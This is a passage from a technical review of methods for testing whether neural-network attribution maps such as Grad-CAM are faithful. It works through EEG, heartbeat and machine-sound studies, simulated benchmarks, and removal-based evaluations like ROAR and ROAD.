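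Most LRP rules also compute scores by multiplying the signal by a weight, so the same shift could affect the sleep results and make beta look more important than it was. The shift is less of a problem for delta, because a 1 Hz wave moves to 0 and 2 Hz and remains in the band.

Vielhaben, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2023), in *Explainable AI for Time Series via Virtual Inspection Layers*, avoid the shift by placing an inverse Fourier transform in front of the trained network. The transform rebuilds the signal from its frequency components, so the network's output stays the same. LRP can then go one layer further back and score each component, and these scores have the same total as the scores over time. Using gradient × input instead of LRP gives the identity above.

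They tested it on sums of sine waves with added noise. A small network had to report which of four target frequencies were present, and did so with more than 99% accuracy. The table gives the share of positive scores that fell on the informative frequencies, first for a transform of the whole signal and then for shorter windows. LRP, integrated gradients and gradient × input had identical results.

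| Window | Little noise | More noise |
|---|---|---|
| Whole signal | 0.94 | 0.80 |
| Half | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| Quarter | 0.67 | 0.55 |
| Tenth | 0.36 | 0.29 |

The scores fall as the windows get shorter, even though the network and signals stay the same. A tenth of a depression segment would be 0.2 seconds. The network in this test was nearly linear, which suits all three methods, so the 0.94 is probably close to a best case.

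Vielhaben and colleagues also examined a network that classified heartbeats from electrocardiograms with 95.3% accuracy. For 44.3% of the test samples, the highest attribution score fell on 0 Hz, the average voltage of the recording, which a cardiologist would not use. They conclude that the network had learned a shortcut. Subtracting the average from each recording and remeasuring accuracy would test this without relying on attribution scores.

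### Beyond the straight-line approximation

The identity divides the total of gradient × input exactly, but that total is only a linear approximation to the score. Suppose a network detects alpha and theta waves occurring together by multiplying their strengths. If the strengths are 2 and 3, the score is 6. The gradient for each strength is the other strength, so gradient × input is 6 for each wave, and the total is 12. Where the score has levelled off, the gradient is zero, so gradient × input would be zero for both waves.

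*Time series saliency maps* (Kechris, Dan and Atienza, 2025) applies integrated gradients to the frequencies instead. The method starts from a silent signal, raises all the waves together to full strength, and adds up the gradients along the way. In the example, each wave now receives 3, for a total of 6. The total always equals the difference between the scores for the real and silent signals. How it is divided between waves that affect the score jointly still depends on the path, and removing either wave in the example would lower the score by the full 6.

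They checked the method on a hand-built network with one filter for waves below 2.5 Hz and another for waves above. For a 1 Hz wave and a 4 Hz wave, the map over time marked regularly spaced moments, and nobody could have worked out the network's rule from these. The map over frequency correctly marked 1 Hz for the first wave and 4 Hz for the second.

On a trained network that estimates heart rate from a wrist sensor, removing the top 3% of frequencies changed the estimate by 66.39 beats per minute on average, compared with 10.13 for the top 3% of time points. This comparison favours frequencies because a regular pulse has most of its energy at a few of them, while removing 3% of the time points leaves 97% of the pulse. Removing the strongest 3% of frequencies, chosen without the network, would be a fairer comparison.

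Frequency alone also can't show whether activity at 30–45 Hz comes from brain or muscle. Kechris and colleagues addressed this problem in a network that detects epileptic seizures by dividing the network's score among statistically independent sources in the EEG, some of which were recognisably muscle activity. Deleting the source with the highest attribution changed the seizure probability by 0.177, compared with 0.0083 for a random source. The depression recordings have only ten electrodes, which limits how many sources this method could separate.

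### Learning which frequencies to keep

Another approach is to search for the frequencies that a network needs to reach its prediction. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Explain EEG-based End-to-end Deep Learning Models in the Frequency Domain*, learn a mask with a value between 0 and 1 for each electrode and frequency range. A value of 1 keeps the original signal, and a value of 0 replaces it with a substitute that a small second network generates to resemble recordings from a similar person. The search favors masks that keep little of the signal but leave the prediction unchanged.

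They applied this to three networks that distinguish positive from negative emotions in the EEG of 15 people. EEGNet's accuracy was 84.9% after they removed the half of the components with the lower mask values, and 48.5% after they removed the other half. With masks calculated separately for each segment, the figures were 72.6% and 50.8%. Removing the components found by an older method, which replaces one band at a time with noise, had little effect.

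The contrast is large and comes from the network's own behaviour. But the search had already looked for components the prediction didn't need, so the test partly measures how well the search worked. The half that the masks kept may also contain most of the signal's power, and removing that much power would harm almost any classifier. Removing the half with the most power instead would show how much the masks add to selecting by power alone.

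The masks are also coarse. Wang and colleagues gave each mask 10 values along the frequency axis, and the signal has 200 samples per second. If the 10 values cover the whole transform, including its mirrored half, each one spans 20 Hz. The lowest would then cover delta, theta, alpha and part of beta, so it could not single out alpha.

Frehr, Pelayo and colleagues (2026), in *Learnable Time-Frequency Masks for Explaining Time-Series Classifiers*, extend such masks to time and frequency together. The masks can use wavelets, which give long windows to low frequencies and short ones to high frequencies, easing the trade-off that blurs short stretches. On two real datasets, no method was best on every criterion. The search also penalises masks that mark places with very little energy, to keep out meaningless noise, so it will tend to miss cases where a network recognises a condition by the absence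 of a rhythm.

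## Simulated brain waves: testing the map where the answer is known

Nobody knows which moments of a depressed patient's EEG a classifier should use, so no one can check the maps of Olbrich and colleagues against the right answer. Sujatha Ravindran and Contreras-Vidal (2023), in *An empirical comparison of deep learning explainability approaches for EEG*, avoided this problem by simulating the recordings. They planted a known difference between classes, trained a network to find it and measured how well twelve attribution methods marked it. Grad-CAM's maps changed, as they should, when the researchers randomised the network's weights or labels. But Grad-CAM was among the least accurate methods at marking when the planted signal occurred.

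### Planting the difference

The recordings came from *SEREEGA* (Krol, Pawlitzki and colleagues, 2018), a simulator published for this kind of test. The user places small current sources inside a model of the head and gives each one a signal. The software calculates the voltage each source produces at every electrode and adds the voltages up. Because the head conducts electricity, a single source reaches all the electrodes, though not equally.

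Each simulated recording lasts one second and has 62 electrodes and 250 measurements per second. Sujatha Ravindran and Contreras-Vidal made three sets of recordings and trained a separate network on each:

- **Time:** four classes of brief peak, with 10,000 recordings each. The peaks are positive at about 60 ms, positive at about 900 ms, or negative at about 500 ms, with two different source regions for the negative ones.
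- **Frequency:** four classes of burst, at 3–8, 8–13, 14–30 or 30–58 Hz. A burst lasts 400 to 600 ms, and its centre falls at random between 200 and 500 ms.
- **Scalp position:** two classes with the same kinds of signal, coming from the left or the right half of the brain.

They added these signals to simulated background activity at five signal-to-noise ratios. At −3.5 decibels the signal has about 45% of the noise's power, and at −23 decibels about 0.5%.

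| Signal-to-noise ratio (dB) | Accuracy, time (%) | Accuracy, frequency (%) | Accuracy, scalp position (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3.5 | 99.5 | 98.0 | 99.0 |
| −12 | 95.4 | 84.5 | 94.3 |
| −16 | 90.2 | 70.1 | 87.8 |
| −19 | 84.9 | 57.1 | 82.1 |
| −23 | 73.7 | 42.0 | 71.7 |
| Guessing | 25 | 25 | 50 |

The network takes the raw voltages as input. Five convolutional layers slide short filters along the time axis, and another layer combines the 62 electrodes. Pooling halves the time axis after each convolutional layer except the last two. A fully connected layer and the output layer follow.

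Ten of the twelve methods have appeared in earlier sections: the plain gradient, gradient × input, deconvolution, guided backpropagation, LRP, Grad-CAM and four of its relatives (Guided Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++, Score-CAM and Layer-CAM). FullGrad adds the gradients of the network's internal constants to those of the input. DeepLIFT compares the network's activations with those for a reference input, here a recording of all zeros, and divides the difference in output among the input values.

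DeepLIFT can therefore credit evidence where the score has levelled off. In the earlier example, the score was $10-\mathrm{ReLU}(10-a)$ and HiResCAM gave the cell zero at $a=12$. DeepLIFT, with a reference of $a=0$, assigns the cell all 10.

### Relevance mass accuracy

For time and frequency, the score was relevance mass accuracy, the share of a map's total that falls on the planted feature:

$$\text{relevance mass accuracy}=\frac{R_{\text{within}}}{R_{\text{total}}}$$

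Suppose a map has these values for the ten tenths of a second in a recording:

| Tenth | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Map | 0 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The values add up to 10. If the planted peak lies in the fourth tenth, the score is 4/10 = 0.4. If the planted feature is instead a burst from the fourth to the eighth tenth, the same map scores 0.9. A flat map would score 0.1 for the peak and 0.5 for the burst, so scores for short and long features aren't comparable.

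The measure comes from *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI*, in which Arras, Osman and Samek (2020) used it on computer-drawn scenes. Each scene has three to ten objects on a plain grey surface, and a network answers questions such as "What material is the tiny cyan sphere?" They scored maps only when the network answered correctly, and reported the best-performing variant of each method.

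| Method | Share on the target object | Share on any object |
|---|---|---|
| LRP | 0.85 | 0.96 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.71 | 0.97 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.58 | 0.72 |
| Gradient × input | 0.43 | 0.56 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.09 | 0.32 |

About two thirds of the average Grad-CAM map fell on the grey surface. The network might use a shadow there to recognise a shape, but shadows can't explain the result for questions about colour, where Grad-CAM also scored 0.09.

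Guided backpropagation did much better, even though it failed the 2018 randomisation tests. Arras and colleagues suspect that those tests are too far removed from the actual prediction to rank methods. Their results show that the method did more than trace edges. About 80% of the attribution it placed on objects fell on the one the question concerned, whereas an edge detector would outline every object in the scene.

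### Robust but poorly timed

In the simulated recordings, DeepLIFT had the highest relevance mass accuracy for both time and frequency, closely followed by LRP and gradient × input. These three results aren't independent, because the version of LRP used here is nearly the same calculation as gradient × input in a ReLU network. Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++ and Score-CAM scored lowest for time, and those three and Layer-CAM scored lowest for frequency.

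Sujatha Ravindran and Contreras-Vidal also repeated the two randomisation tests on all the methods. They compared maps by SSIM and absolute correlation, and counted a similarity above 0.5 as a clear failure. Grad-CAM was among the more robust methods, along with DeepLIFT, LRP and gradient × input. It did well on these tests even though much of its map fell in the wrong place, as with the mirror-image map in the earlier example.

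The plain gradient gave similar maps before and after randomisation, although it had passed the randomisation test on images in 2018. The result evidently depends on the network and the data as well as the method, so passing on photographs is not enough to recommend a method for brain waves.

### Why the timing is poor

Sujatha Ravindran and Contreras-Vidal attribute Grad-CAM's poor timing to pooling. If the convolutions keep the length of their input, four pooling steps that each halve the length reduce 250 time points to 15 cells of about 67 ms each. A single highlighted cell centred on a 100 ms peak would still score about 0.94 after the map is enlarged, so cell size alone does not explain the poor timing.

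The receptive field is a more serious limit. By the fifth convolution, each cell responds to 140 time points, or 560 ms. Neighbouring cells are only 64 ms apart, so about nine can respond to the same moment. If all nine were equally warm, the enlarged map would be warm for roughly 600 ms and score 0.17.

Averaging the gradients probably also contributes. Two of the classes in the time test have the same positive peak, early in one and late in the other. One filter can detect both, and the fully connected layer can tell them apart by position. Take a feature map with four cells and an early peak:

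| | Early | | | Late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Weight for "early peak" | 3 | 0 | 0 | −3 |
| Contribution to the score | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Grad-CAM | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The weights average zero, so this filter contributes nothing to the Grad-CAM map, even though it supplies the whole score. Any colour in the map must come from other filters. Real weights would rarely cancel exactly, but Arras and colleagues found that some of their Grad-CAM maps were blank, and left them out of the averages.

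Layer-CAM, which does not average the gradients, located the peaks better than Grad-CAM. The difference could come from the averaging or from the layers used, because Sujatha Ravindran and Contreras-Vidal describe their Layer-CAM maps as drawing on all the layers, including early ones with finer time steps. HiResCAM maps from the layer used for Grad-CAM would separate the two causes.

### What the frequency score measures

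None of the article's tests measures position on a frequency axis, although it describes them as measuring "temporal, spatial, and spectral precision". The input is voltage over time, and the maps use the same time axis. To build the correct answer for the frequency test, the researchers took the time window of the burst, calculated how it reached the electrodes and marked every point where the result wasn't zero. Since the burst reaches all the electrodes, the score is the share of the map that falls within the burst's time window.

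A map that covers the burst exactly scores 1 whatever frequency the network responded to, so bursts at 10 Hz and 40 Hz would get the same score. The test therefore shows that Grad-CAM is relatively poor at marking when a burst happens, but not whether it can identify the frequency band. The result also doesn't directly apply to Grad-CAM maps of spectrograms, which do have a frequency axis.

The target is also large, covering about 49% of the recording on average given the ranges for the burst's centre and length. A flat map, which marks everything equally, would therefore score about 0.49, compared with about 0.09 in the time test. Most methods scored well for frequency, but the article's summary counts any average above 0.55 as sensitive, which is barely better than a flat map.

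The result matters for the depression study, which computed the spectrum of the stretches of signal that Grad-CAM marked. If Grad-CAM marks the wrong stretches, the spectrum comes from parts of the signal that the network may not have used.

The same simulated data could be used to properly test whether the explanations identify the planted frequency band. For gradient × input, a researcher could use the Fourier identity from the previous section to measure the share that falls in that band. For Grad-CAM, the researcher could convert the recordings to spectrograms, train a new network on them and measure the share of the map that falls in the band's rows.

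### Scalp position

Grad-CAM and Score-CAM did best on scalp position. Grad-CAM has an advantage here because the filters and pooling run only along time. Each feature map keeps a separate row for every electrode until the layer that combines them, so a map from before that layer retains all its detail across the scalp. Many EEG networks combine the electrodes in an early layer, and Sujatha Ravindran and Contreras-Vidal warn that a Grad-CAM map from the last convolution in these networks can't show which electrodes mattered.

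The scoring was different too. Every electrode picks up some of the signal, so the researchers compared maps with the true pattern using cosine similarity. This is the cosine of the angle between two lists of numbers $a$ and $b$:

$$\cos\theta=\frac{\sum_i a_ib_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i a_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i b_i^2}}$$

The cosine similarity of two lists equals 1 if one is a positive multiple of the other. If the signal reaches four electrodes with strengths 1, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4, a map that gives all four the same value still has a similarity of $2.8/(1.47\times2)$, or about 0.95. The measure therefore favors smooth, positive maps over maps with fine detail or negative values.

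Results from the other methods suggest that this head start mattered. Score-CAM, Grad-CAM++ and FullGrad matched the true pattern well, but their maps changed little when the team randomised the labels or weights, so they would presumably have matched it nearly as well if the network had learned nothing useful. Grad-CAM's maps did change, so its good result probably depended more on what the network had learned. Its accuracy also fell faster than the other methods' at the noisiest levels, and the article recommends it for scalp position only when the classifier works well.

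### From simulated signals to real ones

Planting a difference puts the answer in the data, but the network may not use it in the expected way. A network could recognise three of the frequency bands and assign everything else to the fourth. Its evidence for the fourth class would then be the absence of the other bands, so a faithful map need not mark the burst. At the highest noise level, where the frequency network got 58% of recordings wrong, a map may miss the burst because the network failed to detect it.

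A simulated recording is also easier to explain than a real one, because it contains only the planted signal and noise. A map that marked any unusual event would do well. In a real recording, the eyes blink, the jaw tightens and the alpha rhythm comes and goes, whether or not any of this helps the classifier. A harder simulation would add a second burst to every recording, at a different time and unrelated to the class, and a method that marked both bursts would fail. Yona and Greenfeld used distractors this way for images.

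Krol and colleagues note that their simulator's head models also lack sources in the eyes and muscles, and that the simulator doesn't reproduce waves that travel across the brain or the coupling of slow waves to fast ones. Its background noise is probably simpler than real brain noise, whose statistics change over time. They caution that results transfer to real recordings only as far as the simulation's assumptions hold there.

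These gaps weaken the case for DeepLIFT more than the case against Grad-CAM. A method that does well on clean recordings may still fail on recordings with blinks and muscle activity. But the wide receptive fields and the averaging that blur Grad-CAM's timing don't depend on the simulation, and they would also affect a similar network trained on patients' recordings.

### Scoring a map by its likeness to the recording

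Göktepe-Kavis, Aellen and colleagues (2025), in *What does my network learn?*, used real recordings and viewed Grad-CAM more favourably. They trained EEGNet and the 18-layer ResNet18 on two tasks. In one, 26 people looked at pictures of wood, a flower or an apple, and the networks had to identify the picture from the EEG. In the other, 20 people heard tones, and the networks had to distinguish the half second before a tone from the half second after it. Both networks did better than guessing, with accuracies of 52% and 53% for the three pictures and 69% and 63% for the tones.

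No planted answer was available, so the team scored each map by its similarity to the EEG itself. For each person, they correlated the average map with the size of the average voltage at each moment and took the highest correlation over time as an "interpretability score". They computed Grad-CAM maps from an early, an intermediate and a late layer of each network.

| Task and network | Plain gradient | Grad-CAM, early | Grad-CAM, intermediate | Grad-CAM, late |
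|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pictures, EEGNet | 0.39 | 0.72 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Pictures, ResNet18 | 0.41 | 0.63 | 0.53 | 0.48 |
| Tones, EEGNet | 0.32 | 0.64 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Tones, ResNet18 | 0.39 | 0.43 | 0.49 | 0.48 |

Göktepe-Kavis and colleagues conclude that early-layer Grad-CAM scored higher than the plain gradient for every network and dataset. For ResNet18 on the tones, however, the difference between 0.43 and 0.39 was not statistically significant. Early-layer Grad-CAM also resembled the recordings more closely than DeepLIFT did, but DeepLIFT did better when Sujatha Ravindran and Contreras-Vidal measured timing against a planted signal.

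We can't use this score to tell which map is faithful. A copy of the recording, which can be made without the network, would score a perfect 1, and a faithful map can score below zero. Suppose the voltages at four electrodes are 8, 5, 2 and 1, and the network uses only the third. The correct map is 0, 0, 3 and 0, and its correlation with the voltages is −0.42.

Grad-CAM's high score at the first layer follows largely from its formula. A convolution passes the recording $x$ through a filter $f^k$, so, leaving out constants and any activation function, the first feature maps are $A^k=f^k*x$. The weighted sum is then

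$$\sum_k\alpha_k^c\,(f^k*x)=\Big(\sum_k\alpha_k^c f^k\Big)*x$$

The bracket is a single filter, so an early Grad-CAM map is the positive part of a filtered copy of the recording. The rest of the network affects the map only through the shape of that filter. We should therefore expect the map to resemble the EEG. The plain gradient isn't multiplied by the signal, so it doesn't have this advantage. Computing the same score for networks with random weights would show how much of the 0.72 depends on training.

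The zeros for EEGNet also result from the scoring. Its second convolution combines the electrodes, so a Grad-CAM map taken after it has only one value for each moment, which software copies to every electrode. Because the values at each moment are identical across electrodes, they can't correlate with anything, and the maps would score zero even if they marked exactly the right moments.

Göktepe-Kavis and colleagues acknowledge that a network with a low score may still have learned something relevant, since it may have found patterns that averaging hides. Even when the score is high, the network may not have used the activity that the map resembles.

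For recordings from before the tone, Grad-CAM maps were faint and diffuse, like the averaged EEG, while the plain gradient marked much the same moments and electrodes as it did after a tone. Göktepe-Kavis and colleagues suggest that Grad-CAM avoids a leak between the two classes because it keeps only positive evidence. But a network can recognise silence by the absence of the brain's usual response to a tone, about a tenth of a second after the segment starts. The network's output would then be sensitive to the voltage at that moment in both classes, and the plain gradient would be right to mark it, even though this lowers the method's score in the test.

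In ResNet18, the team used the tenth convolutional layer as the late one because the layers after it gave zero gradients. They suggest the network's depth as a possible reason, which is odd, because gradients start at the output and shrink on their way back, so depth should weaken them in the early layers first. If the gradient were truly zero across a late stage of the network, none could reach the tenth layer or the input. ResNet's skip connections can carry gradients around individual convolutions, so the network may have bypassed its deeper ones, or the software may have extracted the gradients incorrectly. Anyone who followed the usual advice to use the last convolutional layer would have got a blank map, even though the network classified the recordings better than chance.

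## Machine sounds: removing a frequency band and comparing the map

None of the studies so far, including those of sleep, lung sounds and depression, directly checked whether Grad-CAM highlights the frequency bands that a network uses. Buck, Cosma and colleagues (2026) did this for industrial sounds in *A Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness in Explainable AI*. They removed one band at a time and compared the change in the network's output with the Grad-CAM map. Grad-CAM's ranking of the bands largely matched their effect on the output for some machines, but was worse than a random ranking for others.

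### Five bands, one correlation

The recordings cover 14 types of machine, including fans, gearboxes and toy trains, with 1,000 training recordings and 200 test recordings of each. All the training recordings are of normal operation, so the network has to detect faults without any examples of them. Buck and colleagues took their network from Wilkinghoff's *Self-Supervised Learning for Anomalous Sound Detection* (2023). By training on a separate classification task, it learns to turn each recording into a list of numbers called an embedding. The anomaly score depends on how far a recording's embedding lies from those of normal recordings.

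The team divided the spectrograms, which reach 8,000 Hz, into five bands of 1,600 Hz. For each test recording, they set one band to zero, ran the network again and noted the absolute change in its output. They also rescaled each attribution map to non-negative values that add up to one, and calculated the mean relevance in each band. If a map is faithful, removing the bands with the most relevance should change the output the most. The team measured this agreement with Spearman's rank correlation.

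Here is the calculation for one invented recording:

| Band (Hz) | 0–1600 | 1600–3200 | 3200–4800 | 4800–6400 | 6400–8000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the map's relevance | 45% | 25% | 15% | 10% | 5% |
| Change in output when removed | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.30 |
| Rank by relevance | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Rank by change | 1 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 2 |
| Squared difference | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 9 |

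The squared differences add up to 12, so

$$\rho=1-\frac{6\times12}{5\,(5^2-1)}=0.4$$

A single correlation of 0.4 over five bands is weak evidence, because a random ranking would reach or exceed that value about 26% of the time (31 of the 120 possible orders).

The paper's description also fits a different calculation, which compares the 200 recordings within a single band. That would test whether removing the band has a larger effect for recordings whose maps show more heat there. The maps could do well on this test even if they put most of their heat in the wrong band every time.

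### The overall figures and the spread

| Method | Overall correlation | Plain average over machines | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 0.884 | 0.82 | 0.529 (ToyDrone) | 0.976 (fan) |
| Grad-CAM | 0.536 | 0.44 | −0.253 (ToyTrain) | 0.922 (ToyCar) |
| Integrated gradients | 0.530 | 0.49 | 0.353 (valve) | 0.949 (grinder) |
| SmoothGrad | 0.400 | 0.38 | 0.090 (bandsaw) | 0.751 (valve) |

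The overall figures match an average taken after Fisher's transformation, $z=\tfrac12\ln\frac{1+\rho}{1-\rho}$, which stretches correlations near 1. ToyCar's 0.922 becomes 1.60, while ToyTrain's −0.253 becomes −0.26. The average of these two, converted back to a correlation, is 0.59, compared with a plain average of 0.33. Grad-CAM narrowly leads integrated gradients in the overall figures, but plain averages reverse their order.

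Someone who monitors one machine needs the correlation for that machine. A user with a ToyCar could rely on Grad-CAM's ranking of the bands, but the correlations for ToyTrain, ToyNscale (−0.154) and bearing (−0.054) were below zero. The correlation for integrated gradients never fell below 0.353. A Grad-CAM map doesn't show whether a machine is more like ToyCar or ToyTrain. To find out, the user has to run the removal test, and its five extra runs per recording already show how much each band matters. The map could still help show when, within a band, the important sound occurred.

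The printed p-values don't help decide which correlations to believe. With the same number of observations, a correlation further from zero should have a smaller p-value. For the bandsaw, SmoothGrad's correlation of 0.090 has a p-value of 0.000, while Grad-CAM's correlation of 0.640 has a p-value of 0.120. For the valve, SmoothGrad's correlation of 0.751 has a p-value of 0.542. If each test compared 200 pairs, the correlation of 0.090 would have a p-value of about 0.2, and the two larger correlations would have p-values far below 0.001.

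Buck and colleagues acknowledge that the test favours occlusion, which also removes parts of the spectrogram and measures the change in output. Occlusion's correlation of 0.884 therefore mainly shows that removing small patches and removing whole bands give similar answers. Occlusion had the highest correlation for nine of the 14 machines, although they describe it as best for nearly all of them. Grad-CAM beat occlusion on ToyCar and ToyDrone.

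Like the 2016 comparison with occlusion, the test also lacks a baseline that ignores the network. Zeroing a loud band alters the input more than zeroing a quiet one, so it will often change the output more. Buck and colleagues note that the maps concentrated on low to middle frequencies, which are typically the most energetic. Ranking the bands by loudness alone might therefore correlate well with the changes in output. If that correlation reached 0.5, Grad-CAM's 0.536 would provide almost no information about the network.

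### Detection without a band

In a separate experiment, the team measured how well the network detects faults without each band, using AUROC as the score. The evaluation set contains different machine types from the development set.

| Band removed (Hz) | Development set | Evaluation set |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.5% | 72.0% |
| 0–1600 | 63.0% | 67.5% |
| 1600–3200 | 68.0% | 68.9% |
| 3200–4800 | 71.0% | 70.9% |
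| 4800–6400 | 70.9% | 66.9% |
| 6400–8000 | 76.8% | 69.0% |

On the development set, removing the lowest band hurt detection most, while removing the highest band improved it. Buck and colleagues suggest that the highest frequencies contain noise that interferes with detection. On the evaluation set, removing the highest band lowered the score by 3 points, and removing the 4,800–6,400 Hz band lowered it most. This doesn't fit their later statement that the lowest band consistently contributed most.

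The best band to remove also differs between machines. The fan and bearing needed the lowest band, while the valve's score improved substantially without 1,600–3,200 Hz. Filtering out the top band for every machine because of the 76.8% would have made detection worse overall on the evaluation machines. The table gives one figure per condition, with no spread over repeated training runs, so differences of a point or two may be noise.

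### Two kinds of removal

The paper describes two ways of removing a frequency band. For the detection scores, the team retrained the network without the band. The section on correlations describes masking the band only in the test recordings, but the overview of the method describes retraining the network for the correlations too.

Masking a band at test time shows whether a trained network uses it, while retraining without the band shows whether a network can do without it. Suppose a worn bearing makes the same rattle at 1,000 and 5,000 Hz, and the network uses only the sound at 1,000 Hz. Masking the lowest band, which contains 1,000 Hz, changes this network's output. A network retrained without that band can learn the rattle at 5,000 Hz and detect the fault just as well. A Grad-CAM map explains an existing network, so it should be compared with the effect of masking that network's input.

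Masking a band can also change a model's output without changing how well it detects faults. Suppose two normal recordings have anomaly scores of 1 and 2, and two faulty ones have 3 and 4. If masking a band adds 5 to all four scores, every faulty recording still scores above every normal one, so the AUROC remains 100%.

The correlations use the absolute change in output, so they treat a band that raises the output the same as one that lowers it. Grad-CAM, however, keeps only positive evidence. In the worked example, suppose that removing the highest band raised the output by 0.30, while removing any other band lowered it. The map then correctly ranks that band last. If we rank the bands by how far the output fell, the two rankings match and the correlation rises from 0.4 to 1.

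This could explain some of Grad-CAM's low correlations. Detection on ToyTrain and ToyNscale improved without the highest band, and both have negative correlations. But ToyCar also improved without it and has the highest correlation, so the pattern isn't consistent. Recalculating the correlations with signed changes would show whether this explanation is right.

The map and the removal test may also concern different outputs. The paper describes Grad-CAM as using the gradients of a class score, but the removal test as measuring a change in the anomaly score. If the code follows this description, even a perfect map of the class score could disagree with the test.

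Buck and colleagues attribute Grad-CAM's uneven results to the structure of its feature maps, which may not align with frequency. But each band covers a fifth of the spectrogram's height, so this test requires much less resolution than separating theta from alpha. Running HiResCAM on the same network would show whether averaging the gradients caused some of the failures.

### Unfamiliar inputs

If a network was trained only on complete recordings, removing a frequency band may change its output just because the input is unlike its training data. Anomaly detectors are especially prone to this because they are built to react to unusual sounds. A detector could give a recording with an empty band a high anomaly score even if it had never used that band.

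A further difficulty is that the team set normalised values to zero, which can represent either silence or average loudness, depending on the normalisation.

In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured how much unfamiliar inputs can reduce a network's accuracy. They replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour. The accuracy of a network trained on intact photographs fell from 76.68% to 0.5%, while a network trained from scratch on the damaged photographs reached 63.53%. The damaged photographs still held most of the information, so the first network's accuracy fell mainly because the inputs were unfamiliar.

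### Deletion and insertion curves

A common removal test uses the map, instead of fixed bands, to choose what to remove. In *RISE*, Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) delete an image's pixels in order from most to least important and record the class probability after each step. The deletion score is the area under the curve of these probabilities. With a good map, the crucial pixels are deleted early, so the probability drops quickly and the area is small.

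Suppose one map gives probabilities of 0.9, 0.3, 0.1, 0.05 and 0 after removing 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100% of the image. Joining the points with straight lines gives an area under the curve of about 0.23. A worse map, with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.6, 0.2 and 0, gives an area of 0.51.

The insertion score instead starts from a heavily blurred image and restores the most important pixels first, so a larger area under the curve is better. Petsiuk and colleagues compared four methods on a ResNet-50. Their own method, RISE, hides random parts of the image thousands of times and averages the masks, weighting each by the class probability it produces.

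| Method | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| RISE | 0.108 | 0.727 |
| LIME | 0.122 | 0.694 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.123 | 0.677 |
| Occlusion with a sliding window | 0.142 | 0.662 |

*Believe The HiPe* (2021) says that its method, which also alters the input, should do well on such curves for this reason. RISE's lead fits that expectation, but occlusion came last, behind Grad-CAM. Altering the input may therefore help only when the method and the test remove pieces of similar size and shape. Occlusion's sliding window was 64 pixels wide, whereas the deletion test removes scattered pixels.

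These curves require no retraining, but each map needs one run of the network per step. *Poly-CAM* (2022) used 224 steps. The curves also don't solve the problem of unfamiliar inputs. Petsiuk and colleagues point out that an oval patch of an image on a plain background might lead a classifier to predict a balloon. They used blurring for insertion to avoid such sharp edges, but constant values for deletion because classifiers can often infer the content of small blurred patches from their surroundings.

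Researchers still use the curves to support claims about Grad-CAM. In *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition*, Ahmed and Syfullah (2026) combined them with a weight randomisation test and concluded that their network's predictions follow the signing hand.

### Retraining after removal

Hooker and colleagues deal with unfamiliar inputs by retraining. Their test, ROAR (remove and retrain), removes the pixels that a method ranks highest from every training and test image, then trains a new network from scratch. If accuracy falls further than it does after removing random pixels, the method probably found informative pixels.

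They demonstrated the benefit of retraining with artificial data that had 16 inputs, only four of them informative. They removed the inputs in the worst possible order, starting with the useless ones. Accuracy fell quickly without retraining, which made this ranking look good. When they retrained the model, accuracy held steady until the 12 useless inputs (75%) were gone and the informative ones began to be removed.

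On photographs, the established methods of plain gradients, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation did no better than a random ranking, and usually did worse. Hooker and colleagues did not test Grad-CAM.

ROAR takes a lot of computation. The full set of experiments used 540 modified datasets, and the team trained five networks on each, 2,700 in all. The retrained network also differs from the network being explained. If two inputs carry the same information, removing the one that the original network used may not lower the new network's accuracy, as with the bearing's rattle.

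*Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) noted that retraining also lets the network learn from the positions of the missing pixels. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) measured this effect on small photographs in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*. A network trained only on the shapes of the removed areas named the class correctly almost 80% of the time, compared with about 85% for full images. If a map traces a horse accurately, removing the marked pixels leaves a horse-shaped hole, which helps the retrained network name the class and makes the map look worse.

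ROAD (remove and debias) instead fills each missing pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours plus a little noise, which makes the hole harder to recognise. When the most important pixels were removed first, the rankings of eight methods with and without retraining had a correlation of 0.84, compared with 0.15 when the pixels were filled with a fixed colour. ROAD therefore skips the retraining, and evaluating one method took 33 seconds, compared with 3,903 for ROAR. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) adds ROAD to the usual curves because of the leak.

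Both tests also give blurry maps better scores, which matters for Grad-CAM. In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, Song, Cha and Seo (2023) smoothed finished maps before scoring them. Smoothing can't add information about the network, yet it improved the average ROAR result in 76 of 81 comparisons and the ROAD result in 78 of 81. One reason is that removing a solid area destroys more information than removing scattered pixels. A network retrained on bird photographs was 71% accurate when half the pixels had been removed at random, but only 28% accurate when a random rectangle of the same area had been removed.

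Grad-CAM's maps are smooth without further processing. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) found that Grad-CAM did slightly better under ROAR than the method the paper proposed, and that smoothing the proposed method's maps made the two methods' results similar. A good ROAR score for Grad-CAM may therefore partly reflect the smooth shape of the regions it highlights.

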